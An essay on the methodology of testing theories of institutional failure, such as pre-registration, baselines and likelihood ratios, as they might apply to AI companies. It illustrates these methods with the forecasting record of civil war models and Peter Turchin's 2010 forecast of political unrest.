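# Do general theories of institutional failure predict problems in AI development? How to test them

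## Prediction, hindsight fit and what a fair test needs

General theories of institutional failure try to explain why states, firms and safety organizations break down. Most are based on cases unrelated to computing, such as civil wars, reactor accidents, space shuttle launches and the decline of once-dominant manufacturers. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied several of these theories to companies that develop AI systems, hoping to anticipate problems there. Whether the theories help is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one tests them.

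A writer typically starts with a theory that explains disasters by mechanisms such as production pressure, ignored warning signals, weak outside oversight and secrecy. The writer searches the public record of an AI company, finds an episode that resembles each mechanism, and concludes that the theory applies. Even if every resemblance is real, this may show nothing about the theory, because a large company has a great many episodes to choose from, the mechanisms are loosely defined, and the writer picked the episodes after they had happened. Someone who searched the records of a well-run hospital for the same mechanisms would probably find an episode for each of them too.

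### The terms of a test

A theory here is a general claim about which conditions produce which outcomes. Most theories of institutional failure do not mention AI, so anyone who applies one needs a mapping that states what each of its terms refers to in AI development. In a theory about ignored warnings, "warning signal" might refer to a failed safety test, a researcher's resignation, a leaked memo or a critical newspaper article, and each choice yields different predictions.

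Accommodation means fitting a theory to facts already known, while prediction means forecasting facts not yet known. Philosophers often define these terms slightly differently. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, counts data as accommodated if someone designed the hypothesis to fit them, and as predicted if it fits them without such design. By that standard, a theory can predict a fact that was already known. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but on the usual account he did not use it to build the theory, so the match still counted in the theory's favor.

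An out-of-sample test rests on the same idea. It checks a theory against cases, possibly past ones, that played no part in building or adjusting it. Such tests are hard to trust because outsiders cannot easily tell which cases a theorist had in mind. In *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Douglas and Magnus observe that it is fairly easy to establish whether a prediction came before the evidence, but much harder to establish whether the evidence influenced the theory.

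Pre-registration removes most of that doubt. The forecaster publishes a dated record of the mapping, the predicted outcome and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a forecaster might predict that an AI company will weaken its safety policy by a certain date, and list which changes would count as weakening. A safety policy is a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The record should also include a baseline, which is a simple forecast that the theory must beat, such as "the trend continues" or the usual frequency of the event.

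### Overfitting and the case for prediction

A theory is overfitted when it matches accidental features of the cases it was built on and so does worse on new ones. *A subtle way to over-fit* (2015) gives a statistical example, with 100 measurements of a quantity that follows a cubic polynomial plus random noise. A polynomial of degree 99 can pass through all 100 points exactly, but only by fitting the noise too. If the analyst fits a curve to 50 of the points and checks it against the other 50, an overfitted curve misses the second half badly, while a cubic should do well on both.

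The philosophers Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use this idea to explain why prediction matters. Their argument starts from noise. Observations contain error, so even a good theory will almost never match them perfectly, and a theory that matches them too closely has probably absorbed some of the error. When the theory is a mathematical model, statisticians can estimate the danger with the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC):

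AIC score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

The first term measures how well the model fits, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The score estimates how accurately the model will predict new data. An extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the first term by more than one, which means making the observed data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Hitchcock and Sober's example of two scientists. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of a data set and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees the whole set before she proposes a theory, and her theory fits all of it. If a reader can inspect both theories and compute both scores, knowing how each scientist worked adds nothing. Often the reader cannot do this, and then Penny's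 success is evidence that she did not overfit, while Annie has no comparable evidence.

Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method behind it fails to guard against overfitting. Someone who measures a desk, reads 150 centimeters and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimeters wide has accommodated the data without doing anything wrong.

Theories of institutional failure are stated in words, so they have no parameter count. Douglas and Magnus argue that theorists can overfit an explanation to known phenomena just as they can overfit a curve to data, and that no formal measure like AIC exists to detect overfitting at this level. Successful new predictions are therefore an important safeguard. To apply a verbal theory to a case, a writer must choose which episode counts as the warning, which body counts as the regulator, and how many months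 may pass between cause and effect. These choices act as adjustable parameters, and each one made after the fact can improve the fit a little.

The date of a hypothesis matters in practice because readers can check it even when they cannot examine the writer's grounds. Some philosophers deny that timing matters in itself, and as a matter of logic they may well be right. John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have independent grounds for it, and that those grounds deserve the credit.

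Dellsén raises a different objection, that accommodation has its own advantage. A scientist who already holds a hypothesis has a motive to fake or bend the data that will test it, but data that existed before the hypothesis are less open to this suspicion. Similarly, someone who makes a forecast about a company and also judges the outcome may judge it generously. A written scoring rule helps, and so does having somebody else apply it.

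### Predictions that could fail

A forecaster learns nothing from the success of a prediction that was almost certain to come true, even if it was published well in advance. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, illustrates this with an imaginary theory of climate. If the theory predicts that it will rain sometime next April, and it does, nobody is impressed. If it predicts rain on 7 of the 30 days and rain falls on exactly 7, people may take some notice, though they will suspect luck. If it identifies the right seven days, they will take a serious interest. If it also gives roughly the right amounts, such as 1.7 inches on April 4 and 2.3 inches on April 9, they will start to think the theory has considerable merit.

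A successful prediction supports a theory more strongly when the result would be improbable without the theory. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, states the formal condition that the predicted observation should have a small prior probability absent the theory. The forecast "an AI company will face a safety controversy next year" fails this condition because, like rain in April, the event is likely whether or not the theory is true.

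Meehl also explains why failed predictions so rarely eliminate theories in the social sciences. A theory T implies an observation O only in combination with auxiliary assumptions A, such as how to measure the theory's terms, and a set of actual conditions C. If O does not occur, at least one of T, A and C is false, but logic alone does not identify which.

A mapping is an auxiliary assumption in this sense. If a company ignores a "warning signal" and no accident follows, a defender can save the theory by replying that the signal was not a genuine one. Meehl compares this pattern, in which successes count for the theory and failures count against the auxiliaries, to playing "heads I win, tails you lose", but concedes that a good deal of ordinary science works this way. A mapping fixed in advance can still be wrong, but a failure then counts against the theory and the mapping together, and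 a revised mapping has to succeed on new cases.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much these precautions are worth. A theory has four mechanisms, and the record of an AI company contains 20 known events. The mechanisms are vague enough that any given event loosely matches any given mechanism with probability 0.3 by chance, even if the theory is false. The probability that a mechanism finds no match among the 20 events is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. The probability that all four mechanisms find at least one match is therefore

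(1 − 0.7^20)^4 ≈ 0.997.

A false theory passes this test nearly every time. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, divided by its probability if a named rival, here chance, is true. A true theory cannot pass with a probability above 1, so the ratio is at most 1/0.997, or about 1.003, and passing is almost no evidence for the theory. The resulting story may still be vivid, because each mechanism will have six matching events on average and the writer can choose the most striking.

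Suppose instead that the writer names one event per mechanism in advance. Chance alone produces four matches with probability 0.3^4, or about 0.008. If the theory is true and each match then has a probability of 0.7, all four occur with probability 0.7^4, or about 0.24. The likelihood ratio is about 30, so a reader who began with odds of 1 to 10 in favor of the theory should end with about 3 to 1.

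The advance test can also go against the theory, as the full range of results shows.

| Named events that match | Probability if only chance is at work | Probability if the theory is true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.240 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.412 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.076 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

Even a true theory misses at least one of its four events about 75% of the time, so a single miss doesn't refute it. Two matches out of four are not evidence for or against the theory.

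These figures assume that whether an event matches a mechanism is independent of whether other events match it and of whether the same event matches other mechanisms. Real events are not independent in this way. One leadership crisis at a company can produce resignations, leaks and a delayed product. If the 20 events amount to five independent ones, the chance of matching every mechanism in hindsight drops from 0.997 to about 0.48. Dependence also weakens the advance test. In the extreme case, where the four named events always occur together or not at all, they count as one piece of evidence instead of four, and the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

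Professional researchers face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case that Leslie Kish described in 1959, in which investigators compared many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting and adjustment to school. They found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some would probably have turned up even if no real connection existed.

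### Baselines, and how experts fare against them

In the invented example, the ratio of 30 depends on the chance probability of 0.3, and nobody supplies that number in real life. If the named events happened 60 percent of the time at any large technology company, the ratio would be (0.7/0.6)^4, or about 1.9. A test therefore needs a baseline, which is an estimate of how often the outcome would occur anyway.

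The same logic applies to probability forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens in 30 percent of years, a forecaster who knows no theory and answers "0.3" every year will average 0.21 over the long run. A theory improves prediction only if forecasts based on it average less than that.

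Experts often struggle to meet this kind of standard. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the best-known evidence, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. For each question, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could compare the predictions with what happened.

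On average the experts barely outperformed random guessing. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces scores from the book, where higher is better. Random guessing scored −0.01, the experts 0.00, and a model that aggressively extrapolated each case's recent past 0.025. Two base-rate models did worse than random guessing. A forecaster who picks the baseline after seeing the results can therefore make almost any theory look good or bad.

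Tetlock also divided the experts by their style of reasoning, using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and extend it to every subject, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand ideas and piece together information that may conflict. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, the foxes did better on calibration (events they gave a 70 percent chance happened closer to 70 percent of the time) and on discrimination (they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that did not). Tetlock and colleagues add that experts with a strong need for closure, a trait they associate with hedgehogs, were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field and to resist admitting mistakes.

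A writer who reads every event at an AI company through one theory of institutional failure is reasoning like a hedgehog. The finding is a reason to discount the confidence that comes from seeing one idea fit everywhere. It doesn't show that the theory is wrong, because it concerns people, and a hedgehog can misuse a sound theory.

Forecasters can do better than they did in the 2005 study. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, and the study gave them little incentive to do their best. From 2011 to 2013, the US intelligence community sponsored a forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions. Tetlock and colleagues found that their best method of combining forecasts was 60 percent more accurate than the simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone.

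More recent evidence comes from social scientists forecasting in their own domains. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments. Participants received historical data on political polarization, ideological preferences, life satisfaction, sentiment on social media, and gender–career and racial bias, and predicted what would happen next. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than three very simple models: the historical mean, a random walk (which in essence predicts that the next value will equal the last one) and a straight trend line. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the general public.

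Grossmann and colleagues found higher accuracy among scientists who had expertise in the domain, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on prior data. Overfitting could explain the advantage of simple models, although scientists who prefer them may differ in other ways too. It is less clear how far these results extend to institutional failure. A trend line is hard to beat when predicting something like average life satisfaction, but it will tend to miss the sudden breakdowns that theories of failure are about. A better baseline for those theories is usually how often such breakdowns occur in comparable organizations.

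### Five questions for any case

Anyone who claims that a theory of institutional failure predicted trouble in AI development should be able to answer five questions. A case with weak answers may still be a good description of what went wrong at a company, but it gives little reason to rely on the theory's next forecast.

1. Did the author fix the mapping first? An author who matched events to mechanisms after the events took place has accommodated them, however good the match.

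2. Did the author name the outcome? Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. Two people who disagree about the theory should be able to agree on whether the outcome occurred.

3. Did the prediction have a date? Forecasters in difficulty often argue that the event nearly happened or that it will happen eventually. A deadline rules out the second of these defenses.

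4. Did the forecast beat a baseline? The comparison should use a baseline that the author chose beforehand, and ideally more than one forecast, since a single success may be luck.

5. Did the result exclude a rival theory? Suppose that a company relaxes a safety rule shortly before a product launch. A theory of gradually eroding standards and a theory of commercial pressure may both give this a probability of 0.7. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, and the event, however well either theory predicted it, cannot help anyone choose between the two.

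## Civil war theories: statistical significance against forecasting power

Research on civil wars allows an unusually clear test of theories of institutional failure because researchers turn ideas such as "weak state" into measured variables, estimate how each variable relates to the outbreak of war, and publish the data. Other people can then check whether the resulting model forecasts anything. Two models from the early 2000s dominate this literature. Both contain many statistically significant variables but predict particular wars surprisingly poorly.

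### Weak states and rebel finance

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) argue that civil wars start where governments are too weak to stop small guerrilla bands. They say 500 to 2,000 active rebels can sustain a long and destructive war if they can hide. Hiding is easier in mountains, in large countries, and where the police are few and the army is corrupt or indiscriminate. Ethnic divisions and political grievances may motivate the rebels, but these exist in too many peaceful countries to explain where wars break out.

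Fearon and Laitin's data cover 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and include 127 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 deaths. The unit of analysis is the country-year, such as Nigeria in 1966, and a war began in 1.92 of every 100 country-years. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each variable raises or lowers the odds of an event. By convention, a variable is statistically significant if an estimate at least that far from zero would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time when the variable has no real effect. Low income per person, a large population, mountainous terrain, oil exports, recent independence and political instability were all significant risk factors, but ethnic diversity, religious diversity and democracy were not significant.

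In *Greed and grievance in civil war*, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) take an economic approach to rebellion. They assume that motives for rebellion, whether greed or exaggerated grievance, are common but opportunities are rare. A rebel group needs money, cheap recruits and some military advantage. Their data set covers 79 wars between 1960 and 1999 and divides each country's history into five-year episodes. Gaps in the economic data reduce their main model to 688 episodes and 46 wars.

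The significant risk factors in that model include low enrollment of boys in secondary school, slow economic growth, a recent previous war, and a large and dispersed population. The best known is dependence on primary commodities such as oil, minerals and crops. For a country that is average in other respects, Collier and Hoeffler estimate a five-year risk of war of 1 percent with no commodity exports and about 22 percent when such exports equal a third of national income. They attribute the difference to the money that rebels can extort from the trade. According to Fearon's later article, *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, the finding led to coverage in *The Economist*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*.

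Fearon and Laitin had added the same commodity variable to their own model and found no significant effect. The two teams also disagree about what income measures. Collier and Hoeffler treat low income as a sign that recruits give up little by joining a rebellion. Fearon and Laitin treat it mainly as a sign of a weak state, though they concede that the two mechanisms are hard to separate. The two theories therefore map income to different causes, and a strong result for income supports both.

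### Significant variables, few warnings

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, compared the statistical significance of the variables in both models with their power to predict. They first used the data to which the models had been fitted. Each model produces a probability of war for each case, so anyone using it for warnings must choose the probability above which a case is flagged. A true positive is a flagged case in which a war began, and a false positive is a flagged case in which no war began.

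At a threshold of 0.5, the Fearon and Laitin model, which leaves out the anticolonial wars and a few others, flagged none of 107 war onsets. The Collier and Hoeffler model flagged 3 of 46, with 5 false alarms. Both models had already been fitted to these same wars, which gave them an advantage that no real forecaster has.

The 0.5 threshold is hard to reach, however. By Fearon and Laitin's estimates, even a country poorer than 90 percent of the others has only an 18 percent chance of a civil war over a decade, or about 2 percent a year. A theory could be exactly right about such risks and still never give a country a probability above 0.5 in any year. Missing all 107 onsets therefore shows that the model cannot predict when and where a war will start, but not that it is wrong about what raises the risk.

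A fairer measure is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with an onset than to a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Oil exports show how a variable can be statistically significant and still add little to a forecast. Fearon and Laitin estimate that a typical country has a 10 percent chance of civil war over a decade, and that the same country would have a 21 percent chance if it exported oil. This is a large effect, and with 6,327 country-years in the regression they could distinguish it from chance. For any single year, though, knowing that a country exports oil raises the forecast only from about 1 percent to a little over 2 percent, so peace remains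 overwhelmingly likely either way. A variable can also add little because it overlaps with another. Income and school enrollment are so closely correlated that Collier and Hoeffler could not use both in one regression, so a forecaster who knows one learns little from the other.

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke conclude that focusing on statistical significance can distort the picture of what matters most for the outbreak of war. Separately from the counts above, they also used cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into parts, fits the model to all but one, predicts the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. This catches much of the overfitting that a check on the original data misses. Without such tests, they argue, the field is unlikely to get far beyond broad statements that income and population matter.

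Cross-validation is also limited because the parts of the dataset usually all come from the same decades. A model can therefore pass by capturing a pattern peculiar to the Cold War, and only a test on later data can reveal this.

### The weak-state model after 1999

Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, ran that check on Fearon and Laitin's model. They took each country's estimated risk for 1999, the last year in the original data, and projected it over the next ten years. If p is the annual risk in 1999, the probability that a war has begun by year N is

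P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1999)

and the count starts again after each war. The test covered 1,310 country-years, in 40 of which a new conflict began.

| Threshold | Onsets flagged (of 40) | False alarms (of 1,270) | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 29 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 245 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 24 | 495 | 5% |

The two successes in the top row, Nigeria in 2004 and 2009, are less impressive than they look. The model gave Nigeria a risk of about 15 percent a year, which the formula compounds to more than one half after five years without a new war. Nothing in the forecast reflected events in Nigeria in either year.

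In the lower rows, at most about one flag in 17 was correct. New conflicts began in 3 percent of country-years, so a new conflict was at most about twice as likely in a flagged case as in a random one. The overall AUC was 0.65, where random guessing would score 0.5, but it ranged by year from 0.43 in 2001 to 0.75 in 2007.

The model's Brier score, another measure of forecast accuracy, was 0.03. A forecaster who ignored the theory and gave every country the 1945–1999 rate of 1.92 percent each year would also have scored 0.03, because nearly all the cases are peaceful and both forecasts are low for most of them.

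Some of the failure is due to how the test was done. The formula gives the chance that a war has begun by a certain year, which is higher than the chance that one begins in that year. This helps explain why the forecasts add up to about 81 onsets when only 40 occurred. Repeating the 2000 forecasts each year would have given a total of about 19, which is too few. Ward, Metternich and colleagues also took their onsets from a different database and held the countries' characteristics at their 1999 values.

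The same article presents a newer model that uses monthly data and counts of hostile events in news reports. On data not used to fit it, the model had an AUC of 0.98 and flagged 199 of 286 country-months of conflict, with 33 false alarms. But almost all of those months belonged to conflicts already under way, and predicting that ongoing wars continue would catch most of them too. Only four conflicts began in the test period. For the month of onset, the model gave a probability of conflict of 0.26 in Senegal, 0.11 in Nigeria, and less than 0.0005 in both Libya and Syria, where the conflicts began in 2011.

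Mueller and Rauh study such hard cases directly. They forecast outbreaks using each country's conflict history and topics extracted from 3.8 million newspaper articles. They found that useful forecasts of hard cases are possible, and that several topics signal a lower risk. This is progress in forecasting, but it doesn't particularly support either theory of why wars start.

### A successful model that declined

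The Political Instability Task Force, a research group backed by the US government, produced a model that seemed to forecast well where others had failed. *A global model for forecasting political instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers civil wars and reversals of democracy from 1955 to 2003. With only a few variables, the model distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80 percent accuracy, two years in advance. The strongest predictor was regime type, divided into five categories. Goldstone and colleagues concluded that political institutions matter more than economic conditions, demography or geography.

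Even if a model is 80 percent accurate, most of its warnings can be false when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 percent of unstable cases and 80 percent of stable ones, and instability begins in 20 of 1,000 cases. The model will catch 16 of the 20 and raise 196 false alarms, so about one warning in 13 will be correct. The warnings may still help a government decide which countries to watch.

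The more serious problem is that the model's predictive power varied a good deal between periods, as Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target*. It peaked in 1995–2004, the same years that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their out-of-sample test, and was relatively poor in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, do not fully account for the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and in another of armed conflict.

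The peak has at least two possible explanations. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, so a relation that held in the 1990s may weaken later. Another is what Ward, Metternich and colleagues call "second-order overfitting", in which researchers try several models and keep one that does well on a particular test set. The test data are then no longer new, even though nobody used them to estimate the coefficients. Nothing suggests that Goldstone and colleagues did this deliberately, but the outcomes for 1995–2004 were known before their article appeared.

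A single successful out-of-sample test shows only that a relation held in one more period, which may have been a favorable one. Repeated tests in periods chosen beforehand, with the failures reported too, would be stronger evidence that the relation is stable. Applying a theory of state failure to AI companies assumes even more stability, because the type of organization changes as well as the decade.

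### Models meant to explain

Defenders of the civil war models can object that the models were meant to explain wars rather than forecast them. This objection has some force for Fearon and Laitin's model. In 2012 Jacqueline Stevens cited their article in the *New York Times* as evidence that political scientists forecast badly. Ward, Metternich and colleagues, who favor forecasting, call that claim "wildly off the mark" because the article does not focus on forecasts. Fearon and Laitin write that their variables "postdict" war fairly well, which is a more modest claim than forecasting it. The objection is weaker for Collier and Hoeffler, who introduce theirs as a model that "predicts the outbreak of civil conflict".

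A true explanation can also forecast poorly. If poverty makes a country vulnerable to civil war and an unpredictable event, such as a coup or a leader's death, sets off the war, then nobody can predict the year the war will start from data on poverty.

Ward, Metternich and colleagues reply that researchers should hesitate to say they can explain civil war merely because they have found statistically significant variables. A good explanation should generate accurate predictions, even if only as probabilities. Forecasting also requires deciding in advance which factors count, whereas someone explaining an event afterward can choose among them. Many commentators on the Arab Spring, for example, chose social media as the cause because it was new, although unemployment, slow growth and aging dictators were also present and had long been used to explain revolts.

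They give an example of what can happen otherwise. Laitin and Fearon later examined individual cases their model had got wrong, including Burkina Faso, where it had predicted a war that did not occur. They found their proposed mechanisms at work, but the conflict had not escalated, and they took this as support for the theory. A war would also have counted as support, which is close to Meehl's "heads I win, tails you lose".

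The objection is weakest when authors give policy advice. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, points out that any policy prescription includes a claim about future consequences, so it is a prediction. For example, Fearon and Laitin recommend that donors make aid to governments fighting civil wars conditional on how those governments conduct the war. This advice is sound only if the conditions would change what happens.

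A fairer test of Fearon and Laitin's central claim would compare it with rival explanations. They argue that state weakness identifies countries at risk better than ethnic diversity or grievance does, which could be true even if every model forecasts badly in absolute terms. Collier and Hoeffler made such a comparison on their original data. Their opportunity model fitted better than their grievance model, but a formal test could not reject either in favor of the other. Repeating the comparison on later wars would reveal more about the theories than counting how many wars each model predicted at a probability threshold of 0.5.

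Even a clear winner in forecasting would not establish which mechanism causes civil war. Bowlsby and colleagues warn against treating predictive success or failure as proof for or against a mechanism. Newspaper topics can help to forecast a war without causing it. If low income forecast wars reliably for decades, Fearon and Laitin could still attribute them to weak policing, and Collier and Hoeffler to cheap recruits. To decide between the two theories, a researcher would need a forecast from each for cases where they predict different outcomes, such as a poor country with an effective police force.

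## Turchin's 2010 forecast of political unrest by 2020

In 2010 Peter Turchin, then a professor of ecology and evolutionary biology at the University of Connecticut, forecast growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. During the nationwide protests and riots of 2020, journalists returned to the forecast, including Chan (2020) in *This Scientist Predicted 2020 Would Bring Major Upheaval*. The civil war models were fitted to wars that had already happened, whereas Turchin published his forecast in advance. He therefore has a better claim to a successful prediction than most theorists of institutional breakdown, though it is less clear how much this success supports his theory.

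### The theory and its index

Turchin based the forecast on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone proposed to explain early modern revolutions. Goldstone was later the lead author on the Task Force model. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, compare revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly and researchers can measure it, but the event that releases it, such as a killing by the police, is nearly impossible to predict.

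The pressure has three sources. When workers are plentiful, wages lag behind economic growth and ordinary people become relatively poorer. Employers and owners gain from the same trend, so more people become rich or educated enough to want elite positions, but the number of positions hardly grows. Turchin calls this elite overproduction, and he and Korotayev regard the resulting conflict within the elite as the most important driver of instability. Meanwhile, the state runs up debt and loses the public's trust.

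The Political Stress Indicator, written Ψ, is the product of three components:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

- Mass Mobilization Potential (MMP) = (1/w) × (urban share of the population) × (share of the population aged 20 to 29). Here w is the relative wage, meaning workers' wages divided by GDP per person.
- Elite Mobilization Potential (EMP) = (1/ε) × (e/s). Here ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person, e is the elite's share of the population, and s is the number of government employees per head of population.
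- State Fiscal Distress (SFD) = (national debt/GDP) × (1 − T), where T is the share of people who trust the government.

Turchin did not count the elite directly. In the model, its share of the population grows whenever the relative wage is below a fixed level w₀:

de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

where μ₀ sets the speed. The elite then divides whatever the economy produces beyond workers' wages, so ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labor force. Substituting this into the second component gives EMP = e²/[s(1 − λw)]. Elite numbers enter squared because a larger elite splits the surplus into smaller portions and also competes harder for government jobs.

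The wage series therefore drives two of the three components, so the index rests on less independent evidence than three components would suggest. In *Age of Discord II*, Turchin tracks elite competition separately, through the largest private fortunes, the cost of elite education and polarization in Congress, but the index does not include these measures.

An invented example shows the effect of multiplying. Suppose the relative wage falls from 1.00 to 0.80, the elite grows from 2.0 to 2.4 percent of the population, debt rises from 60 to 72 percent of GDP, and distrust rises from 60 to 70 percent. Half the population is in the labor force, and nothing else changes.

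| Component | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MMP | 1.00/0.80 | × 1.25 |
| EMP | (2.4/2.0)² × (0.5/0.6) | × 1.20 |
| SFD | (72/60) × (70/60) | × 1.40 |
| Ψ | 1.25 × 1.20 × 1.40 | × 2.10 |

Because the model multiplies the components, the index more than doubles even though no component rises by more than 40 percent. Multiplication also magnifies errors, so an analyst who overstates each of the three factors by 10 percent overstates the change in the index by 33 percent. The index has no natural unit. If it doubles, unrest should become more likely, but the model does not convert the increase into a number of riots or deaths.

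### What the forecast fixed and left open

In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that in early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked a number of scientists for ten-year forecasts. He answered that both the United States and western Europe were "likely" to become less stable over the following ten years. This forecast specified a decade, a region and a direction, but no measure of instability, so strikes, demonstrations, riots and assassinations could all qualify. Turchin also didn't say how large the rise would be, what level would count as failure, or what probability he meant by "likely".

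Turchin already had a working model in 2010, but there was no room for it in *Nature*, and he didn't publish the details until 2013. The index that he and Korotayev show uses data up to 2011. Readers therefore have no dated record of the model as it stood in 2010.

Even the forecast's period later became less definite. In a January 2017 blog post, *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, Turchin said the 2010 forecast was about the 2020s, but three years later he and Korotayev scored it against 2010–2020. Unrest could well grow in one decade and peak in the next, but accepting unrest in either decade as a success gives the forecast twenty years to come true.

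### The 2020 assessment

Turchin and Korotayev took their data from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which compiles yearly figures for more than 200 countries. They used its counts of anti-government demonstrations, defined as peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people, and riots, defined as clashes or violent demonstrations of more than 100 people. They excluded revolutions, purges and major government crises as too rare in mature democracies to show a trend.

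In the United States, both series peaked in the late 1960s, stayed low until 2010 and then rose about tenfold. Riots dominated the 1960s peak, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots. Britain followed a similar path after a peak in the early 1980s. Turchin and Korotayev conclude that the forecast was accurate.

Their data end in 2018, and they finished the analysis in January 2020, so the protests over the police killing of George Floyd did not influence it. In a postscript they add that the forecast was for the whole decade, not any one year. Popular accounts credit Turchin with foreseeing the upheaval of 2020 itself, which he did not claim there.

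The large share of peaceful demonstrations weakens the result somewhat. Goldstone and Turchin built the theory to explain revolutions, civil wars and state breakdown, whereas a march of a few hundred people against a government policy is normal in a democracy. But riots also rose, and they are closer to the kind of unrest the theory covers.

### What the rise is evidence for

The best argument for the forecast is that it went against the trend. By 2010, violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and extending that trend would have meant predicting more calm. Turchin and Korotayev cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argued that violence had declined in both the long and the short run. However, the Lexington Institute's 2010 comment on the forecast, *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*,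 describes pessimism as "the order of the day" after years of weak job growth and a deep recession.

A rough calculation suggests that the forecast's success is some evidence for the theory. The American data contain one comparable rise between 1946 and 2010, in the 1960s. If such a rise begins in about one decade out of six, and "likely" means a probability of 0.7, the likelihood ratio against chance is 0.7/0.17, or about 4. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 10 in favor of the theory would move to about 4 to 10. However, one earlier rise is too little data for a reliable base rate, and the counts had fallen so low by 2010 that they had much more room to rise than to fall.

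That ratio is also based on the assumption that Turchin had named the measure beforehand, but he and Korotayev chose demonstrations and riots when the decade was nearly over. Their reasons are sensible, and Turchin (2020) writes in a June blog post that almost all the indicators they examined went up, which makes deliberate selection less of a worry. But if riots had stayed flat while demonstrations rose, he could still have claimed success without contradicting his 2010 text.

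Some of the rise may reflect changes in how the archive's compilers found events. The counts start to jump around 2011, and the archive links to the news reports behind each event for 2011 through 2019, according to publisher's notes reproduced by Duke University Libraries. The timing may be a coincidence, or the compilers may have begun to search differently. A reader of Turchin's blog asked why the American line was flat around 2003, when there were huge protests against the Iraq war. Turchin replied only by naming the data source. One explanation is that the archive counts events, not participants, so a few enormous marches add little to the count. Turchin and Korotayev checked the riot counts against an independent database and found similar broad trends, but that comparison stops in 2010, so it cannot confirm the later rise.

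Turchin and Korotayev present the European results as further evidence of instability in the West, but these could just as well count against their explanation. Turchin's 2010 model covered only the United States. Korotayev and three colleagues published one for Britain in 2017, when most of the decade was over. Nobody had fitted a model for France, Italy or Spain, yet unrest there followed a remarkably similar course after 2010. A shared cause would produce the same pattern whatever the index was doing in each country. That cause could be the financial crisis or the example of the Arab uprisings, and Korotayev has co-written an article on the latter, "Arab Spring and Its Global Echo". He and Turchin acknowledge that the index leaves out foreign influences of this kind.

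A defender could reply that the index may have risen in all five countries because wages and trust were deteriorating in each, but someone would have to calculate it. Countries where the index was falling would be the informative cases. Until someone does this, five countries that moved together count as little more than one success.

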